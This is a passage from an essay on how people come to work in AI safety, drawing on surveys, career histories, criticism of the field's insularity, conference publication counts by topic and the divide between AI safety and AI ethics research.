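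Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data, and her argument doesn't depend on the exact percentages. She writes that the surveys and many conversations suggest that deliberate efforts make a large difference to people's careers, even though one might expect careers to be too chaotic for anyone to influence on purpose. The results show that groups and careers advisers reached many of the people whom funders now value, but neither these results nor more success stories can show how many of those people would have found another way in.

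### From a campus group to a job

Bergal also asked several people whose work she admires how they came to do it. She admits she picked them herself, and most of their histories are lightly edited summaries written by Claude. The histories are still useful for showing what a student group does that a course might not.

Adam Kaufman had worried about superintelligence since he was young but assumed it wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the AI safety group's reading group and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Kaufman then did MATS at Redwood, took time off from his degree and stayed on as an employee. He imagines that without the club he "would have just been more depressed and confused".

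Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard before the student group he later directed formally existed. Someone gave him *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and he joined the seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such risks. He later attended a long workshop and Redwood's interpretability bootcamp, interned at Redwood, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. He gives much of the credit to older students who kept telling him to apply for things.

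Kaufman emphasises his friends, and Wu the people who believed in him and made sure he didn't get lost. Neither singles out what the group taught. A professor can provide some of this support, but a course ends after a term, while a student group can keep encouraging someone for years. Wu's story also suggests that part of a group's apparent effect comes from students who would have met anyway, since they were already having dinner together.

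Neel Nanda's history is better evidence that something changed his path, because he had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. But he lists a novel-length piece of fan fiction, a summer programme, Cambridge's effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships, and nobody could say which of these was essential.

### Who the entrants are

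Open Philanthropy reports that 61% of respondents to the 2020 survey had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Forty-four per cent had done their undergraduate degree at one, compared with about 15% in a 2019 survey of the wider effective altruism community. Of the 2020 respondents, 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

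Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the credit that respondents gave to local and university groups. This rose to 53% when Open Philanthropy gave more weight to people whose careers it expected to be more valuable. These groups were older than many others, so they had more time to influence people. The advisers may also have known more graduates of these universities. Some respondents had founded or run the groups they credited.

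These figures describe people who entered the field several years before most alignment courses began, and some of them worked on other risks, such as pandemics. More recently, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Of the 93, 32 were technical researchers, 26 studied AI's interaction with society, 25 worked in governance and 10 worked in philosophy or similar fields. Two-thirds had a doctorate or were completing one. About 47% lived in North America, 44% in Europe and fewer than 10% elsewhere.

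The mix of disciplines partly reflects how Bo and colleagues recruited. They found most participants through one conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and sought out people from underrepresented areas when needed. Their results therefore can't show what share of newcomers to AI safety are engineers or philosophers. Most participants, 77 of the 93, identified with more than one research area.

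The field's gender balance is even harder to establish. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the effective altruism community in 2020 was 71% male and 76% white, and that 82% were aged 34 or under. But many effective altruists work on global health or animal welfare, so these figures are only a rough guide to AI safety. A representative survey would need a list of everyone in the field, which probably doesn't exist, since the headcounts of 2022 and 2025 are disputed.

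### Whether courses reach different people

There is no good evidence on whether credit courses attract different students than campus groups do. One student in Barak's class at Harvard was already helping to run the AI safety group, so the two overlapped there. A class open to a whole university, like the philosophy course, seems more likely to attract people who would not go to a meeting about human extinction.

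Courses may also reach people later than their first contact with the ideas. Respondents to the 2020 survey first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, on average. Most early alignment courses were for graduate students, who are usually older. Such a course would let many students learn the technical side of something they already cared about. An introductory undergraduate course like Stanford's CS120 is more likely to be a student's first encounter with the subject.

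Rethink Priorities also found that people who weren't men were more likely to have first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, and to say that personal contacts or local groups had been important to them. This could mean that a friendly student group brings in people whom websites don't reach. It could also mean that women with no friends in the community never hear about effective altruism, in which case a course in the ordinary catalogue would help.

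An older survey suggests that courses could meet a need. In early 2021 the non-profit AI Safety Support asked people interested in AI safety what they were missing. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, people in academia were much keener than those in industry on reading lists, overviews and project ideas, all of which a course can provide. Those in industry were more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships. Only 27 academics and 38 people from industry answered the question about missing information. One organiser estimated that about half of all the survey's respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. She also recalled that many people wanted help that already existed but that they hadn't heard of.

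People also move from non-credit courses to universities. Among 61 people who answered a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals, most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, but many planned to apply for, start or finish a doctorate or another degree.

On the first day of class, teachers could ask students how they heard about the course and whether they have ever been to an AI safety group. If nearly all of them had, the course would be training people already interested in the field more than attracting new ones.

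### How the community produces its own knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the field as outsiders. They began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding it heavily through his FTX Future Fund. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says they started by looking at whom the fund supported. They noticed that people drawn to the field often came from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, with some from philosophy. This is an observation from their research, not a count.

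A 2024 study in *First Monday* examined the AI safety community's forums, careers advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. It concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's recruiting and research reinforce each other, because people who join after reading the forums may later write posts that newcomers read.

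Very little of this concerns classrooms. Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate the usual route with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus organisation, reads *Superintelligence* and online debates, and takes a job at a technology company. Their example doesn't mention a professor. In the podcast, Ahmed mentions students asking for courses on alignment, but as a sign of how quickly institutions "fell for this hype".

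Her most direct evidence about teaching suggests the opposite. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the FTX fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching so that they could do research. Some treated the money as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. A donor can therefore bring a professor into the field without any students being taught about it. Open Philanthropy's course grants could also free professors from a class, but so that they could prepare a new one.

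Ahmed is a committed critic of the field, and her description is more convincing than her view that universities fell for hype. Other sciences also have forums, favourite books and careers advice. This community would be unhealthy if it failed to hear good objections, and a map of its institutions can't show whether it does. The journal issue had a similar problem, because its contributors reviewed one another's work. Its editors wanted a supportive review process because earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative.

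### Does narrow recruitment narrow the ideas?

Critics call the field insular for its social and funding ties as well as for missing citations and unread journals. According to Transformer, funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in the same few cities can mistake groupthink for truth. Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the *First Monday* issue, told Hendrix that donors had built a funnel that drew scientists and policy specialists into a very specific ideology and obscured other paths.

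Some people inside the community share part of this worry. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, first drafted in December 2022, points out that recruiters have an incentive not to worry much about whether their arguments are sound. Many outreach organizers were not AI experts, and some participants may have accepted the conclusion without hearing a strong counterargument.

The surveys are consistent with the charge. One of the 2020 rankings covered 34 organisations, writers and meeting places, all from effective altruism or neighbouring circles. No single influence received more than 10% of the credit, but this doesn't show that people entered the field by very different routes, because someone could hear much the same arguments from a dozen of these influences.

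One possible drawback is weaker research. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" AI with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language saw it too readily. The paper treats the risk of scheming as serious, but notes that most claims of it come from a small, overlapping set of people who already expected very powerful AI soon. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone and looked only at alignment, so the result doesn't show that the field is worse than the rest of machine learning.

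Insularity has had advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for his team, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers but can simply message someone he knows. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years has good reason to post results online and work with trusted colleagues.

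That is a good defence of how the field shares its results, but a weaker defence of where it recruits. Starting a reading group at a university without one wouldn't delay anyone's paper. People who didn't attend the same retreats can also come to trust each other, though it takes longer.

The community is also less uniform than its critics imply. LessWrong readers argued under Bergal's post about whether field-building had done more harm than good. One said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could count as products of earlier efforts to recruit people worried about existential risk. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for those companies should also credit it for the wider effort to prevent catastrophe, and that without this effort the world would face the same dangers less prepared. Another reader thought that some programmes were extremely good and others extremely bad,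 depending on whether they sent people into jobs that rewarded building more powerful AI. Nearly everyone involved accepts that the danger is serious, but they disagree about fundamental questions.

University courses could bring in people who don't accept that, or who know about something else. Professors of robotics and game theory have already built alignment courses around their own subjects. But universities have narrow communities too. About 71% of the people Bo and colleagues surveyed worked in academia, and the technical researchers among them collaborated across disciplines less than the others did. One doctoral student's adviser cared only about better benchmark scores and building AGI, so the student planned to include other questions in a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A theorist avoided studies with human participants partly because she feared colleagues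 would dismiss them as women's work.

Where courses are taught also limits how much they can widen entry to the field. Harvard, Stanford and Oxford have some of the best-documented alignment courses, but they also had three of the four most influential student groups in the 2020 survey, so their students already had a way in. A course at Utah, Pavia or Shibaura, or one that students elsewhere can join over Zoom, will probably do more to bring in people the groups have missed.

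## Publication counts: which methods spread, and when

The dates of published papers can show which methods spread first and whether any courses existed at the time, while surveys rely on people's memories of what influenced them. At three leading machine-learning conferences, AI safety rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The rise began too early for university courses to have started it, though they may have helped it continue.

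### Eight years of conference papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
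|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Random mistakes by the language model can't explain this rise. Even if all nine safety papers from 2019 were mistakes, the model would have mislabelled only about one paper in 300. At that rate, it would have wrongly labelled about 40 papers as safety papers in 2026, far fewer than the 999 it labelled that year.

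The papers the model left out in the early years are a bigger concern. Plenty of researchers were already studying how to fool image classifiers in 2019, yet the model found only nine safety papers. Its safety class is meant for work on frontier models and misalignment, while reliability and explainability have a separate class. A 2019 paper on saliency maps would therefore probably not count as safety, but a 2025 paper on sparse autoencoders would, although both methods are used to explain what a network is doing. The table is better evidence of growth in safety research on recent kinds of model than of growth in all research that might make AI safer.

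About 91% of the 2,328 safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals by topic mostly describe those three years.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
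| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |

Interpretability ranks first partly because the researchers split some related topics into separate categories. Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all concern attacks on models or defences against them, and together they have 783 papers.

Model organisms are models that researchers give a flaw to study it. Harvard's applicants made one for Homework Zero by fine-tuning a model on bad examples. Five papers in eight years is surprisingly few for such a well-known method, but each paper is counted under only one topic, so a paper that builds a deceptive model to test a lie detector might be counted under deception or monitoring instead. Some of this work also skips conferences, which many safety researchers find too slow, according to Transformer. The conference totals reflect what academic reviewers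 accepted, which may be quite different from what safety teams work on.

### Interpretability rose before the courses did

From 2020 to 2022, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at these conferences. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, when very few credit courses on alignment existed. NeurIPS is the last of the three conferences each year and takes submissions in May, so researchers had submitted the 2023 papers before the main wave of courses began that autumn. Alignment courses therefore cannot have started the rise of interpretability.

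There were only 101 safety papers in 2023, so interpretability's lead may have been small. But even if it did overtake robustness a year later, the new courses would have had only a few months to contribute. Bootcamps and reading groups are harder to rule out as a cause, because several were running by 2022.

Preprints show the same pattern. In 2026 a LessWrong user compiled a genealogy of the field, with 323 dated events from 2005 to mid-2026 and keyword counts of papers on the preprint server arXiv.

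| Year | Interpretability | RLHF and related methods | AI safety overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 81 | 43 | 427 |
| 2023 | 125 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 657 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

The number of interpretability preprints had already doubled in the year before the table starts, from about 34 in 2020. The 2025 count of 657 interpretability preprints matches the conference total by coincidence. Each column comes from a separate search, so the columns overlap and the first two are not strictly subsets of the third.

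The compiler trusts the shape of these curves more than the numbers. Searching for the word "interpretability" alone had brought in so many ordinary machine learning papers that dropping the term cut the count severalfold. The compiler also collected recent years in much more detail, and warns that the number of events in a given year reflects how much somebody recorded. Incomplete collection can also make recent output look too low. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* describes an apparent fall in alignment preprints, which its researchers suspected came from failing to collect some recent papers.

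From 2021 to 2025, the number of interpretability preprints grew 9.5-fold, while the number of safety preprints as a whole grew 10.9-fold. Much of the growth in interpretability was therefore part of a general growth in safety research. Company prestige and easy exercises may explain why people chose interpretability over robustness, but an explanation of the wider growth has to cover the other topics too.

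RLHF spread differently. Its count grew 71-fold, with the sharpest jump in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. According to the genealogy, this happened because companies adopted RLHF as a standard way to fine-tune language models, so it stopped being a specialist safety topic. The conference figures fit this explanation, since they include only 457 papers on alignment training in eight years, about a quarter as many as the RLHF preprints from 2025 alone. All seven syllabi compared earlier teach preference training, but companies had made it important before most of those courses existed.

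Grant money doesn't explain the timing of interpretability very well either. The genealogy lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, but the amount of research on the subject is about 37 times what would be expected from that sum. Comparing topics by their labelled grants would badly underestimate what funders and companies contributed, because the labelled total leaves out company salaries and probably many general grants to organisations that do interpretability among other things.

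### Could courses have kept the growth going?

Courses could still have contributed to the growth after 2023. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, and students from the first wave of courses had time to write some of them.

Course projects can't directly account for many of the papers. Harvard's class of about 70, in groups of two to four, would produce around 25 final projects. If ten universities ran a course that size every year and one project in ten became a paper at one of these conferences, that would make 25 papers a year, or about 3% of the 2025 total. Even if all 250 projects became papers, they would make up only a third of that total.

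A course could have a larger effect by changing what students do next, since a doctoral student who switches to alignment may write several papers and later supervise others. That takes years, so the effects of the 2023 courses would only be starting to appear in the 2025 and 2026 figures. Neither the conference study nor the genealogy records which courses an author took, so they can't be used to distinguish authors who switched because of a course from those who would have written the same papers anyway.

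The conference data are public, so someone could compare universities that started a course with similar universities that didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety's share of papers rose from 2% to 8% at universities with a course and from 1% to 5% at those without:

*difference in growth = (8 − 2) − (5 − 1) = 2 percentage points*

The apparent benefit from the course depends on how growth is measured. The share grew fourfold at universities with a course and fivefold at those without one, so a comparison of growth rates would favour the universities without one. Researchers would have to choose the measure in advance and check, over several earlier years, which kind of growth the two groups had shared.

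Anyone using publication counts to measure a course's effect would also have to account for hiring. A university that starts an alignment course has often just hired an alignment researcher, whose papers would add to the count whether or not they taught. Leaving out papers by the teacher and the teacher's doctoral students would help, but it would also exclude some of the students the course influenced most, so the estimated effect would probably be too low.

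Class lists would provide the cleanest evidence. With students' permission, a university could check how many first-time safety authors had taken its course and compare them with people on the waiting list.

### Who writes the papers

The conference researchers also searched the papers' full texts for ties to a fixed list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a tie, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. The listed organisations were producing far more papers, but the number of papers without a known tie grew faster, from 4 to 804.

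When each paper is credited only to the organisation presumed to have led it, MATS has the most papers, with 48. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, has 46 and Google DeepMind has 42. This method favours MATS because a fellowship counts as the host even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements, while a company counts only if its staff led the work. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

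The 48 papers that mention MATS are about 2% of the total, which is impressive for one programme, though most safety research takes place elsewhere. This share probably understates MATS's influence, since a former fellow who publishes from a university or company two years later may no longer mention it. About 5% of the papers (120) acknowledge Open Philanthropy, which funds many of these organisations.

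Missed ties are unlikely to explain the fall in the share since 2019. The researchers estimate that their search missed about 10% of affiliations, which would raise the 2026 figure only from 150 to about 167. For the share to have stayed at its 2019 level, about 530 of the 954 papers would need a tie, so the search would have had to miss more than 70% of them. The 2019 share rests on only nine papers, but even if two of the five ties were wrong, it would still be 33%, twice the 2026 share.

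A more serious problem is that the search could find only organisations on the list. An earlier catalogue, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, had a similar problem. One reader complained that it included a paper on robustness with DeepMind co-authors but left out a related university paper with about four times as many citations. The reader thought this bias hurt junior doctoral students most. A safety group at a university that isn't on the list would look like part of the unconnected mainstream, even if everyone in it had come through a reading group.

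If Chinese universities account for much of the growth in safety research, North American courses can't explain that part of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts papers at six conferences in the broader category of "responsible AI", which includes safety, privacy, fairness and transparency. China's count rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while the United States' fell from 788 to 394. American output seems unlikely to have really halved in a year when the total grew by 19%, so a change in how the data record authors' countries may explain part of the shift.

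### New research or new labels?

Papers could also have entered the safety class because researchers began to describe familiar work differently. The terms have shifted. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an AI researcher recalls a colleague who said they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the colleague might have said the opposite.

Stanford HAI's figures give some support to the relabelling explanation. The number of responsible AI papers at the six conferences rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but their share at the general conferences stayed at around 8%. At that share, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS would have accepted about 216 responsible AI papers in 2019, while the language model classed nine of their papers as safety. For 2025 the same estimate is roughly 950, much closer to the 744 classed as safety.

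If the broad category kept a constant share while safety grew 18-fold as a share of all papers, safety papers must have replaced papers on other topics in the category, or papers on those topics must have started using safety terms. Alternatively, Stanford HAI's keywords may have missed many of the newer papers. Its count of security and safety papers grew by 23% between 2024 and 2025, while the language model's count of safety papers doubled. A fixed list of keywords can easily become outdated when researchers coin new terms this quickly.

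Counts of safety research depend heavily on how it is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, defines it much more broadly in *How we define AI safety*, as work on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal side effects in real use. Tests of whether a medical classifier still works in a different hospital would fit this definition without mentioning misalignment. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports an especially large jump in safety research in 2023, though it was still a tiny part of all AI research. Growth under such a different definition makes it less likely that the conference results are due only to how one model classified safety research.

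An older post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate how much useful work academics were already doing under other names:

*relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)*

*C* is the share of AI research on capabilities, and *CS* is the part of it that also helps with short-term safety. *S* is the share directly on short-term safety, and *SL* is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term risks. Suppose *C* is 90%, *CS* 5%, *S* 4% and *SL* 10%. The share of AI research that helps with long-term risks is then 0.0045 + 0.004, or 0.85%, which would be 23 of the 2,701 conference papers in 2019. If *SL* is 50% instead, it would be about 115 papers. Nobody has a reliable way to measure *SL*, so people can look at the same papers and reasonably disagree about whether academics were neglecting safety or already doing a lot of it.

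Relabelling can't account for all the growth, because some of the subject matter, such as jailbreaking chatbots, hardly existed in 2019. A good test of its effect would be to rewrite the abstracts of a few hundred older papers on robustness and explainability in current terms, without changing the research they describe, and run the classifier again. If many of them moved into the safety class, relabelling would explain much of the growth.

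The best explanation for most of the growth, on present evidence, is that mainstream researchers took up new safety topics. Relabelling probably contributed a fair amount, and missed ties to known organisations probably contributed little.

Researchers can take up a topic without sharing the worries behind it. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers, which its creator built by following citations from about 350 papers. The creator, a former trader who had spent about a month on the subject, thought that most papers were not substantive and that their authors were publishing to get citations and jobs. That judgement is harsh and comes from a newcomer, but the conference researchers also found that language models were poor at judging how much a paper matters for existential risk, and didn't score it. The rise to 8.3% therefore doesn't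 show a 25-fold increase in progress on preventing catastrophe.

### Could joint courses bring safety and ethics closer?

Safety researchers seem to work mostly apart from colleagues in AI ethics, even if safety research now comes largely from ordinary academics. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Their figures for each field are lower, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a collaboration between the camps counts against both. Judging by these percentages, about half of all collaborations would have stayed within one camp if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp. The divide is still large when the 83.1% is compared with that baseline.

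Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most networks of co-authors depend heavily on a few prolific people, so the 58% is only weak evidence of a special problem between these two fields.

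Only 16.9% of pairs of researchers, one from each field, can reach each other in five steps or fewer through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when field labels are assigned at random. This is a better sign of the distance between the fields. The fields overlap more in what people study. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for shared problems in 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers, and found that both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Ethics papers deal more with injustice and harms that have already happened, and safety papers more with risks from future capabilities.

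These shared problems would suit a joint course. Students could use interpretability methods to check whether a hiring model relies on an applicant's ethnicity, then ask the people it affects what a fair decision would look like. Roytburg and Miller suggest a similar exchange of methods. They also propose tests that require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly, so that students or researchers have to face any trade-off between the two.

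Putting both subjects on the syllabus may not be enough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the two sides share a venue but talk past each other. A course with a fairness lecture in week 4 and an extinction lecture in week 9 could easily have this problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer structured disagreement and work on a common problem. Princeton's student debates and Northeastern's mixed teams already provide formats for these.

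Separate courses could widen the gap between AI safety and AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a discipline's boundaries affect whom the public treats as an expert, especially when departments, conferences and funders are organized around them. A university that teaches "AI safety" in computer science and "AI ethics" in philosophy may train two groups of students who never meet.

Roytburg and Miller's network couldn't yet show whether joint courses help, because it leaves out everyone with only one paper in the collection. That excludes 78% of authors and probably most recent students. A university could test this by counting how many students from a joint course later write a paper with someone from the other field, and comparing them with students who took only a safety or an ethics course.
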